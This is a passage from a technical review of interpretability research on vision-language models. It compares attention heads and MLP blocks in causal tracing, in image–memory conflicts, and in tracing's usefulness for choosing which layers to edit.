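Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, compared drawing boxes with answering questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. They too report a small number of shared heads and partly separate routes in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the target object's visual tokens with an average token reduced box accuracy from 84.5% to 19.6%, but spatial-relation accuracy only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The model evidently needs much less precise information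 to relate two objects than to draw a box. The LLaVA-1.5-7B results provide little evidence about spatial relations, because the model's accuracy on these four-choice questions was about chance (24.8%) before any intervention.

Several models and tasks have small sets of influential heads, but the sets differ between tasks. The head that fetches a shirt's colour may have little effect when the question is where the shirt is. None of these searches scored MLP blocks, so finding strong effects in a few heads is not evidence that attention matters more than MLP blocks.

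### Relational heads and written reasoning

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied a more abstract choice. They showed models two sets of shapes with the same pattern, such as small, large, small, and gave both sets the same invented name. The models then had to choose which of two new images to give that name. One image showed new objects in the same pattern, and the other showed the original objects in a different pattern.

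One experiment on Gemma-4-26B replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a run in which the two candidate images were swapped. Most heads had almost no effect. One head in layer 28, near the end of the network, strongly supported the choice based on the pattern, and one in layer 12 supported the choice based on the objects. In six other models from the Gemma-4, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, a few heads again accounted for most of the effect on the pattern-based choice, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network.

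These patches do not show what information the late heads carry, because swapping the images also changes the correct answer from "A" to "B". A head that carries only the chosen letter would therefore score as highly as one that compares patterns. The researchers also found that removing the three strongest heads lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, more than removing three random heads did. This suggests that the heads matter beyond the original task, although removing any three influential heads might lower accuracy more than removing three random ones.

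The most important result for causal tracing is that Gemma-4-26B needed its three strongest heads to answer directly, but could solve the task without them when it reasoned first. The intact model chose the matching pattern 99.7% of the time when it answered directly, and removing the three heads reduced this to chance. When Minegishi and colleagues let the damaged model write out its reasoning before answering, it chose the matching pattern 100% of the time.

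One explanation is that the model described the pattern in words and compared the descriptions, which may require different heads from comparing the images. Another is that the three heads mainly carry the final choice to the last token. After written reasoning, the text may already contain that choice, and other heads can copy it from there. In either case, knowing which heads the model needs for a direct answer doesn't reliably show what it can do without them.

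V-SEAM and most other tracing studies of VLMs score a single word that the model must produce immediately after the prompt, so their results describe that way of answering. If a model first writes "The shirt is red", attention must still bring the colour from the image to the position just before "red". The model can then compare the written colour with the words of the question. Patching only the position before the final "yes" would mainly find components that read the written reasoning, even though the image determined what the model wrote.

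To trace such an answer, researchers would have to patch the positions of the generated words as well as the prompt. They would also have to choose whether to keep the original reasoning after a patch or let the model write new reasoning. If they keep it, the score measures how the model uses the words it has already written. If the model writes new reasoning, the score also includes any change in its description of the image. A head that fetches the shirt's colour could have almost no effect when the original reasoning is kept, but reverse the answer when the model writes new reasoning.

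## Which block decides when the image conflicts with memory or text?

The searches for colour heads do not show how attention and MLP blocks each contribute to choosing an answer. A photograph of a blue strawberry is a useful way to test this. If someone asks the model what colour strawberries usually are, the picture supports "blue" and the model's stored knowledge supports "red", so the two answers compete within a single run.

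"Decides" can mean, among other things, selecting an answer or contributing most to its logit. Conflicts between the image and memory or text help to separate these two meanings, because a block can raise the logits of both "red" and "blue" without helping to choose between them.

### Blue strawberries

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset for this kind of test, called Visual-Counterfact. They chose objects with a typical colour, found pictures of them on white backgrounds, and changed the hue inside each object's outline while preserving its texture and shading. This isolates colour better than V-SEAM's edits, which generate new content for the whole region. The new colours came from those that LLaVA-NeXT considered least likely for the object, without close pairs such as red and orange. (Another part of the dataset reverses the usual sizes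 of two objects.)

The three VLMs tested named the colour in the altered picture correctly in 82–84% of cases. When asked for the object's typical colour, they were right in 84–87% of cases with the original picture but only 38–47% with the altered one. The altered picture often overrode the models' stored knowledge, even though the question was not about the picture.

Golovanevsky's team also applied the logit lens to LLaVA-NeXT. When the question was about the typical colour, that colour gained probability in the middle and late layers, but the colour in the picture often overtook it in the final layers.

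### Swapping activations between two questions

Lietzow and colleagues used 467 of the colour pictures to compare attention heads with MLP blocks in five models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, and PaliGemma with 3 and 10 billion. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could not make this comparison with their blue-banana patches, because the patches replaced whole vectors.

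The models answered two questions about each altered picture. The visual question was "What color is this strawberry here?" and the memory question was "What color is a strawberry usually?" Accuracy on the memory question ranged from 17.7% in the smaller Qwen model to 55.7% in the larger one. The analysis covers only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

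The researchers first swapped the last token's residual stream between the two runs. Inserting the visual question's vector into the memory run changed half of the memory answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse swap changed half of the visual answers. They conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need further computation to override it with memory. The 19-layer gap, found in LLaVA-NeXT, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the reverse swap changed half of the answers only at the last layer, where such a swap always succeeds.

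This order could be consistent with the logit lens readings, even though the typical colour rose in those readings before the picture's colour overtook it. The lens shows which colour leads at a given layer, while a patch shows which answer the later layers produce from the patched vector. A vector from layer 12 could cause later heads to copy the colour from the picture even if the lens would not yet decode that vector as "blue".

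### Removing heads and MLP blocks

Lietzow and colleagues then patched every head and every MLP block separately at the last token. They called a component "promoting" if patching in its output from another run moved the answer strongly towards that run's answer, in both directions of the swap, and "suppressing" if it moved the answer the other way. In each model, 2.5–4.8% of the heads were promoting or suppressing, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

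To test whether the models needed these components, the researchers set the outputs of a whole group to zero at the last token. They counted how often the answer changed to the competing colour:

| Model | Promoting heads removed | Memory / visual answers changed | MLP blocks removed | Memory / visual answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% / 1.4% | 3 promoting | 74.0% / 1.4% |
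| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% / 2.4% | 2 promoting | 28.8% / 1.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% / 7.5% | suppressing | 23.8% / 1.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% / 0.8% | suppressing | 18.2% / 0.0% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% / 1.7% | suppressing | 11.3% / 1.1% |

The promoting heads are only 1.6–3.8% of all heads, yet removing them changed 68–96% of the memory answers and very few visual ones. An answer counted as changed only if the model switched to the competing colour, so general damage to the model would not explain this pattern well. Removing the suppressing heads, which were fewer, changed at most 19.2% of the memory answers.

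Part of the asymmetry may still come from a difference in the margins between the two answers. These models tend to favor the picture, so "red" may have led by a small margin on the memory question and "blue" by a large one on the visual question. The same disturbance would then change more memory answers than visual ones. Comparing the margins measured before the ablation would show how much this matters.

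MLP blocks had a weaker effect, changing 11–74% of memory answers and 0–1.4% of visual ones. Lietzow and colleagues infer that attention heads determine which source the model uses and that MLP blocks then amplify stored knowledge when that source is memory. However, only the Qwen models had MLP blocks that promoted the inserted answer. The figures for the other three models come from blocks that had worked against it, so the MLP results do not all measure the same function.

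The groups also differ in size. In the smaller Qwen model, removing three MLP blocks had almost as much effect as removing nine heads, which suggests that MLP blocks play more than a minor role in that model.

The effect of removing a single head also varies by model. In the larger Qwen model, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the researchers removed the whole group stayed the same whichever single head they removed. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of the memory answers.

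### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues divide the classified heads into routing heads, which control what information reaches the answer, and writing heads, which put the answer's colour into the residual stream. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the classified heads' attention that went to the image was about 19 to 24 percentage points higher on the visual question than on the memory question. In PaliGemma, that share stayed about the same, so the content these heads picked up from the positions they attended to probably differed between the two questions.

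The researchers identified writing heads by subtracting each head's output on the memory question from its output on the visual question and applying the logit lens to the difference. For a small set of late heads in every model, the picture's colour was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens in more than 80% of examples. For most of the other classified heads, the colour was almost never in the top 20, but removing those heads still affected the answer.

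So some attention heads write a colour word without an MLP block to translate their output. This goes against a strict version of the V-SEAM account, in which attention only supplies the cue. But here the colour is both the cue and the answer, whereas the answers to V-SEAM's questions are yes or no.

The subtraction also doesn't show what a writing head does in each run. A difference that favours "blue" could mean that the head adds "blue" on the visual question or that it suppresses "blue" on the memory question. Suppression would fit the ablations better, since removing a head that suppresses "blue" would change the memory answer to "blue" and leave the visual answer unchanged. Applying the lens to the two outputs separately would show which explanation is right.

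### Changing the picture instead of the question

Both runs in the main experiment use the same blue strawberry. A head that copies "blue" from the picture in both runs has nothing to restore in a patch, so this search is likely to miss it. Lietzow and colleagues therefore ran a second search in which they kept the question the same and swapped the altered picture with the original. This is closer to V-SEAM's design. Removing the promoting heads from this search had a different effect:

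| Model | Memory answers changed | Visual answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues see this as support for their conclusion, because even 40.6% is well below the 68–96% of memory answers that changed in the main experiment. But in three of the five models, removing these heads changed more visual answers than memory answers. Visual answers in those models therefore also depend on particular heads, some of which the main search could not find. "Vision by default" is too strong if it means that visual answers need no specialised heads.

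The results for MLP blocks hardly changed. Removing the MLP blocks that this search selected affected at most 1.5% of visual answers, compared with 10–71% of memory answers. This is evidence that those blocks do not decide the answer at the last token when a question asks the model to name a colour it can see. Other MLP blocks could still contribute, especially if several do the same work.

### Conflicts beyond colour

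Lietzow and colleagues tested whether the promoting heads were specific to colour by writing questions about 42 images from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that violate common sense. One shows a snowplough clearing sand, so the answer from memory is "snow" and the answer from the picture is "sand". Depending on the model, only 17 to 33 of the items produced different answers to the two questions.

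A new search on these items found most of the same promoting heads, including 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT and all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the promoting heads found in the new search changed 38.1–59.3% of the memory answers and 3.7–14.3% of the visual ones. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT. The heads evidently do more than write colour words, although the samples are small.

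The researchers acknowledge that their main contrast may partly reflect how a model handles two wordings, such as "here" and "usually", instead of how it resolves a conflict. They propose testing both questions with both pictures. If a head resolves conflicts, its effect when the sources disagree should be larger than the separate effects of changing the question and changing the picture would predict when added together. They tested no model above 10 billion parameters. They also intervened only at the last token, which may underestimate the effect of components that act earlier in the prompt.

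Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, also used WHOOPS! images and found a similar division with the logit lens. In one example, a picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3-12B, attention outputs tended to favour the picture's answer ("sun"), while MLP outputs tended to favour the usual one ("moon"). In LLaVA-NeXT, the MLP blocks favoured the usual answer most strongly at the final layer.

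They tested only the attention part of this account by intervention. They chose 20 heads that favoured the usual answer and 20 that favoured the picture's answer, then changed how much attention these heads gave to text and image at the last token. In LLaVA-NeXT, this moved the share of usual answers from 27% to as high as 74% or as low as 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. Because each setting changed both groups together, the experiment does not show which group was responsible.

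### Following instructions about which source to use

In another kind of conflict, the prompt contains an image and a text that support different answers, along with an instruction to rely on one of the two sources. For example, the image might show two people while the text describes three. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions and found attention heads that promote the answer from whichever source the instruction names.

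Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchors*, measured the contributions of attention and MLP blocks to this choice. Using the logit lens, they take the highest logit that any instruction token gives to a word for the instructed answer, such as "two" or "2". They call this the answer's signal and calculate the competing answer's signal in the same way. If S(h) is the signal of the instructed answer and C(h) that of the competing answer, the margin is

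Δ(h) = S(h) − C(h)

The change in the margin across a layer splits into two parts, one for the attention output a(l) and one for the MLP output m(l):

attention contribution = Δ(h(l−1) + a(l)) − Δ(h(l−1))

MLP contribution = Δ(h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)) − Δ(h(l−1) + a(l))

Replacing Δ with S gives each block's contribution to the signal of the instructed answer. Made-up numbers show how the two measures can disagree:

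| Stage | Instructed answer | Competing answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After attention | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After the MLP block | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The MLP block adds 3 to the signal of the instructed answer, and attention adds 2. But the MLP block adds even more to the signal of the competing answer, so it narrows the instructed answer's lead by 0.5, while attention widens it by 1.5.

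Zhang, Xu and colleagues found this pattern in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a similar one in InternVL3-8B. In the early layers, attention strengthened the instructed answer without much changing its lead over the competing answer, apparently because it brought in information from both sources. In the deep layers, attention widened that lead. MLP blocks still strengthened the instructed answer, but they often narrowed its lead. The researchers call this "semantic inertia", meaning that the language model's learned expectations pull against the instruction.

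The figures for MLP blocks are logit lens attributions, not the results of interventions, and they were measured at the instruction's tokens rather than at the last token. The formula for the signal, as written, omits the final normalisation, so an MLP block could raise both signals partly by making the vector longer.

Interventions provide some of the evidence for attention. In layers 20 to 25 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stopping the last token from attending to the instruction sharply reduced how often the model followed it, while stopping it from attending to the picture or the text had little effect. The researchers then selected the 40 heads that contributed most to the margin, about 5% of the total, and set their outputs at the instruction's tokens to zero. On questions the model had answered correctly from the text, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell by nearly 60 percentage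 points. Removing 40 random heads made almost no difference.

Amplifying the same share of heads had the opposite effect, and the model followed the instruction in almost 60% of the cases where it had previously ignored it. But the researchers never removed or amplified MLP blocks, so they tested only the attention half of the claim that attention decides and MLP blocks resist.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, confirmed that a few attention heads influence the answer in four newer VLMs. For each conflicting prompt, they also ran the model with the picture alone and with the text alone, then patched head outputs from each of these runs into the run with the conflicting prompt. They chose the 30 heads that moved the answer towards the picture when patched from the picture-only run and towards the text when patched from the text-only run.

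They then raised these heads' attention scores for one source and lowered them for the other. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 47.3% of answers matched the picture before the change. That share rose to 79.5% when the change favoured the picture and fell to 1.3% when it favoured the other source. The same change to 30 random heads from the same layers raised the share to only 54.8%.

The strength of this change limits what it shows about ordinary processing. For the highest-scoring head, it multiplied the weight of one source relative to the other by about e^60, which in practice stops the head from reading the other source. Pan and colleagues show that the answer depends on what these heads can read, but an MLP block could still make the comparison afterwards.

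### Replacing MLP outputs

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, intervened directly on MLP blocks. Its dataset, CLEVR-CONFLICT, pairs pictures with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. In a logit-lens analysis, LLaVA's answer settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen's switched abruptly in the late layers.

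Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where each model settled on its answer changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The researchers attribute the difference to the work being concentrated in a few places in one architecture and spread out in the other.

The 73.3% and 23.4% are shares of very different totals. Qwen followed the text in at most 19.3% of cases, so 73.3% of those is at most about 14% of the dataset. LLaVA followed it in up to 90.8% of cases, and 23.4% of those is about 21%. The replacement could therefore have changed more answers in LLaVA. Qwen's text-following answers were also exceptions to its usual behaviour, and a small change may have been enough to reverse some of them.

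After further tests, the researchers called the MLP "necessary but not sufficient". It favours the answer that language suggests only if conflicting text has already activated that answer. Strictly, the MLP was necessary only for the answers that changed, since about a quarter of Qwen's text-following answers and three quarters of LLaVA's did not change after the replacement.

If replacing an MLP block's output changes the answer, that does not show that the block selected between the conflicting sources. As with any patch, the output may carry a selection that an earlier attention head made.

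### Attention that works through MLP blocks

To trace the connection between the two kinds of block, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, used conflicts between stored facts and false text. The prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then ask where it is. The question either names the tower or shows a picture of it. They measured the model's preference as

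M = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer in the text)

Most of the seven VLMs gave the stored answer more often when the question used a picture than when it used a name. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on building locations, where it gave the stored answer 2.2% of the time with a name and 83.0% with a picture.

The researchers removed MLP outputs at the tokens for the tower, five layers at a time, in one model from each of three families. This made the models less likely to give the stored answer when the question used a picture. The effect was strongest in early layers of the Qwen and Gemma models and in layers 9 to 14 of the Ministral model. MLP blocks at these positions therefore help supply the stored answer. Lietzow and colleagues could not have measured this effect because they removed MLP outputs only at the last token.

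Next, the researchers stopped the tower's tokens from attending to the false statement. When the question used a name, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the test with the MLP outputs at those tokens restored to their values from an ordinary run. Attention had therefore affected the answer largely through the MLP blocks.

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the false statement normally suppresses recall of the stored fact in later MLP blocks. When the building was pictured rather than named, blocking attention made little difference, and they suggest that the model recognises the building too late for suppression to work. In support of this, inserting visual-token vectors from late layers into the first layer lowered the share of answers that gave the stored fact nearly to the level for named buildings.

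The restored MLP outputs may instead have carried the false location themselves, along with a weaker version of the true one, because they came from a run in which the tower's tokens had access to the word "Tokyo". Either way, attention determined what the MLP blocks contributed, which then affected the answer, so neither kind of block made this choice alone.

### Does attention select and the MLP amplify?

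"Attention selects, MLP amplifies" partly describes what Lietzow and colleagues, Zhang, Xu and colleagues and the ICML study found, but "amplifies" does not mean the same thing in each. A pure amplifier would strengthen whichever answer was already ahead. Suppose attention gives "red" a lead of 1 on the memory question and "blue" a lead of 1 on the visual question, and an MLP block triples both leads. Removing the block would reduce each lead from 3 to 1 without changing either answer. If removing a block turns "red" into "blue", the block must do more than amplify an existing lead.

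A different small model fits the ablations better. Let D be the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The picture always contributes −1. If the question contains "usually", attention heads send a signal r = 1, otherwise r = 0, and an MLP block adds 2r:

D = −1 + 2r

On the memory question, D is +1 and the model answers "red". Removing the heads sets r to 0, and removing the MLP block removes the 2r term, so either ablation gives D = −1 and the answer "blue". On the visual question, D is −1 even without the heads or the MLP block. The heads determine when the model uses its memory, and the MLP block adds the term that reverses the answer. Similarly, in the smaller Qwen model, both ablations changed most of the memory answers and almost none of the visual ones. The MLP block is "necessary but not sufficient" in the sense that the memory answer requires it, but it adds nothing unless r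 = 1.

In the other models that Lietzow and colleagues tested, attention heads mattered much more than the MLP blocks the researchers removed, and some heads wrote colours directly. The *Instruction Anchors* results fit the slogan less well, because deep MLP blocks increased support for both answers and often reduced the instructed answer's lead. This is closer to weakening a selection than to amplifying it. In the ICML study, MLP blocks strengthened the text's answer once the text had activated it.

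The best-supported finding across studies is that a small set of attention heads strongly influences which source the model follows. There is weaker evidence that MLP outputs tend to favour answers that stored knowledge or language makes likely. How much MLP outputs matter varies widely between models, and researchers have mostly tested them in a few layers or at one position.

These results do not refute V-SEAM, because Wang and colleagues used questions for which the picture was the only relevant source, and the model had to compare the picture with a word in the question. An MLP block could be important for turning "red" into "yes" but have little influence on whether the model follows the picture or its memory. The results do count against extending V-SEAM's conclusion to every kind of choice, because when two sources compete, attention heads often select between them, and some of these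 heads also write the answer.

V-SEAM measures only the correct answer's logit, which may explain some of the remaining difference. An MLP block can score highly on this metric even if it narrows the margin between the correct answer's logit and those of other answers.

Researchers could test both choices with yes/no questions about the blue strawberry. The answer to "Is this strawberry blue?" is "yes", and the answer to "Are strawberries usually blue?" is "no". Patching attention and MLP outputs between these two runs, and scoring the difference between "yes" and "no", would show which blocks select the image or memory as the source of the answer. Patching between runs that ask the first question about a blue strawberry and a red one would show which blocks turn the visible colour into an answer. If attention had the larger effect when the question changed and MLP blocks had the larger effect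 when the picture changed, both accounts would be right about the same model.

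## Does tracing tell us which block to change?

If a block identified by tracing really produces the answer, changing that block should be a good way to change the answer. Researchers have used traces to choose which weights to edit, which outputs to strengthen and which parts of a model to train. These interventions also test the traces, as long as the researchers compare the effects of changing the traced block with those of changing other blocks.

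### Editing facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in a single MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. For example, the edited model might complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they edited layer 6 because of its average tracing score over many facts.

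Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts success for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, added noise to the subject of each prompt and restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. A layer's tracing score was its highest recovery rate at any token. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer:

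rewrite score = [P_edited(false) − P_original(false)] / [1 − P_original(false)]

Tracing gave little indication of which layer to edit. If the best layer were the one where tracing finds the fact, the tracing score and the rewrite score would rise together, but their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

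These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. Even so, tracing explained only about 2% of the variance that remained after accounting for the choice of layer.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when they edited GPT-J to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

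One suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Many layers could then be edited to store a fact, even if only some of them normally do. On this view, tracing shows where information passes in an ordinary run, while editing shows where a change can determine the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited block produced the original answer.

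### Later studies of language models

Tracing can be a better guide to where to edit when researchers average over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing scores with editing success across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing still worked in layers with low tracing scores. Dream's tracing scores seem sound, because removing MLP blocks ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did (0.98).

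The layer that tracing identifies for a single fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 with one prompt and layer 12 with another. The evidence is a handful of prompts, but anyone who needs to choose one layer to edit would face this problem with any fact.

Choosing the layer by trial edits works better than choosing it by tracing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for the single layer that gave the best average result on each dataset. On a dataset of biographies, editing this layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 82.6% in GPT-2 XL, against 68.9% for the layer chosen by tracing. In Gemma3-12B the figures were 85.4% and 68.2%. These figures favour the best layer because they come from the same data used to select it, but the researchers also found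 that a layer chosen on one dataset usually worked well on others.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, offer a more positive answer. They agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. They instead looked for the MLP blocks that add a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, to the subject's vector. One method was to train a classifier on each layer's activations and find the layers where it became much better at naming the sport. Edits to these blocks held up better when the researchers changed the question to multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on some of the original facts, which might have brought back the rest.

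Their explanation is that output tracing tends to identify components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. If an edit changes only those components, the fact remains in earlier vectors, and the model can still retrieve it when asked a different question. V-SEAM's late MLP peaks at the last token could correspond to components of this kind. Editing them might change a "yes" to a "no" without changing what the model can report about the shirt's colour.

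Wang and Veitch (2025) give a warning about attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They reproduced an experiment that had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 heads. The original researchers chose the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added the average difference between the two kinds of output to those heads' outputs. The same procedure on 16 random heads was much less effective.

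However, when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected ones. For five of the 24 single heads they drew at random, training an edit to that head alone worked as well as training one across all the heads. The selected heads had looked special because the first procedure used the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit.

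### Rescaling attention heads in V-SEAM

Wang and colleagues also used one set of measurements to choose heads and to decide how strongly to change them. After their layer-by-layer trace, they masked one head at a time with the average of the others in its layer, and measured

Δp = P(correct answer with the head masked) − P(correct answer)

They averaged Δp separately over the questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. "Positive" heads are the ten whose masking most lowered the probability of the correct answer on the first group, and "negative" heads are the ten whose masking most raised it on the second. They made new lists for each question type.

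If c is the absolute size of a head's average Δp, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest values in its group, then

λ = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

When the model answers a question, the method multiplies each positive head's output by 1 + λ and each negative head's output by 1 − λ. If three positive heads have c values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, their λ values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the method multiplies their outputs by 1, 1.5 and 2. For negative heads with the same λ values, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0. The method therefore doubles the strongest positive head's output, sets the strongest negative head's output to zero, and leaves the weakest head in each group unchanged.

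These are the average accuracies on the GQA questions:

| Change to the heads | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72% | 87.04% |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.57% | 87.29% |
| Positive heads removed | 82.34% | 82.26% |
| Negative heads removed | 88.51% | 90.85% |
| Positive and negative heads rescaled | 89.48% | 91.65% |

The object scores in these averages match the results for animals and vehicles alone. With indoor objects included, LLaVA rises from 83.57% to 89.05% and InstructBLIP from 86.61% to 91.73%, so the overall result is similar.

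Removing the negative heads alone produced about four fifths of the gain in both models, so most of the improvement comes from suppressing heads that seem to push the model toward wrong answers rather than from strengthening heads that might carry a useful cue. On colour questions, rescaling raised LLaVA's accuracy from 76.13% to 80.27%. Removing its ten positive colour heads lowered it only to 74.40%, so other components can apparently supply most of what these heads contribute.

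The random control shows that removing ten random heads does not improve accuracy, but it does not test doubling some random heads and weakening others. Applying the same multipliers to random heads would be a fairer comparison, and Wang and Veitch's results suggest also searching for the best multipliers for those heads.

The "positive" and "negative" labels also overlap. Four heads appear in both of InstructBLIP's lists for colour, although Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as mutually exclusive overall. A head can appear in both lists if it strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Masking it would then lower the probability of the correct answer when the model is right and raise it when the model is wrong, even though the head carries no misleading information about colour.

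### Testing the heads on other questions

The main results come from the same questions the researchers used to select the heads. The negative heads are defined as those whose removal helps most on the questions the model got wrong, so removing them is almost guaranteed to bring some improvement on those questions.

Wang and colleagues therefore also selected heads using random samples of the data, although they still tested on the full set, including the sampled questions. With 10% of the data, LLaVA's average rose from 83.57% to 86.30%, about half of the gain from using all the data. InstructBLIP's rose from 86.61% to 88.23%, about a third of the gain. They call these results comparable to those with all the data, which somewhat overstates how well the smaller sample worked.

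Overlap cannot explain all of this improvement. If LLaVA had corrected every mistake in the 10% sample and nothing else, its accuracy would have risen by about 1.6 points. It rose by 2.7, so at least 1.1 points came from questions outside the sample. For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives at least 0.3 points.

POPE provides a more independent test, since its questions come from a different dataset. They cover randomly chosen objects in the random subset, common objects in the popular subset, and objects that often appear with something that is in the picture in the adversarial subset. With heads chosen on GQA, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.5% on the random subset, from 85.8% to 86.6% on the popular subset and from 83.5% to 84.3% on the adversarial subset. InstructBLIP gained 1.5 to 1.8 points. On 3,000 questions, a gain of 0.8 points is 24 more correct answers.

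Part of this gain comes from a greater tendency to answer "yes". After rescaling, LLaVA recognised 79.8% of the objects that were present in the popular subset, up from 76.7%. If half the objects are present, as in POPE's design, its accuracy on absent objects must have fallen from 94.9% to 93.4%. By the same calculation, accuracy on absent objects fell in five of the six combinations of model and subset. The two models had been too cautious about saying "yes", so making them generally more likely to say it improved their scores.

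A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain the results on COCO-QA, which asks open questions. Rescaling raised LLaVA's accuracy on colour from 80.48% to 82.35% and InstructBLIP's from 65.54% to 68.49%. On questions about animals, LLaVA's positive heads placed an average of 83.8% of their attention inside the object's box, compared with 7.1% for the negative heads. These results support the claim that some attention heads bring in useful information about objects.

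These results provide no evidence about MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues never rescaled one. Even if rescaling one improved accuracy, that would not show that attention and MLP blocks do different jobs either. In the earlier worked example, where attention supplies the colour and the MLP block turns it into most of the answer, the yes-minus-no difference for a red shirt is 2.5. Multiplying the attention output by 1.5 raises it to 3.75, and multiplying the MLP output by 1.5 raises it to 3.5, so both changes strengthen "yes".

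### Editing early MLP blocks

Basu and colleagues did intervene on MLP blocks. Their tracing had pointed to the first few layers of LLaVA, so they developed an editing method for those layers, called MultEdit. For a question such as "Which city is this building located in?", they record the input k to the second weight matrix of an MLP block at the last token of "this building". They then use gradient descent to find an output z at that position that makes the model give the desired answer. If W is the original matrix, the edited one is

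W_new = (λW + z·kᵀ)(λI + k·kᵀ)⁻¹

With this matrix, the block's output for k becomes a weighted average of the old output and z:

W_new·k = (λ·Wk + |k|²·z) / (λ + |k|²)

With λ set to 0.01 and k of length 1, the new output for k is about 99% z, and the output for inputs at right angles to k doesn't change.

On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, editing one early block raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 for reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. The method worked about as well for adding facts about obscure landmarks.

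Basu and colleagues also found that editing the early MLP blocks worked better than editing middle or late ones, as the trace had suggested. But edits to the middle and late blocks also had substantial effects, and the researchers cite Hase and colleagues on this point. Among the early layers, they chose layer 2 because edits worked best there.

The method searches for a vector that will produce the desired answer, so success shows that later layers can use such a vector, but not that the block supplied the answer before the edit. The researchers did not try editing attention weights, which might have worked equally well.

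The test on unrelated questions also doesn't check whether an edit changes answers about other buildings. If the vector for "this building" in layer 2 contains little information about the picture, k will be similar for every building. An edit that makes LLaVA answer "Seattle" for the Space Needle could then make it answer "Seattle" for the Taj Mahal. Asking the same question about photographs of other buildings would show whether the block had stored a fact about one building or a new response to the phrase.

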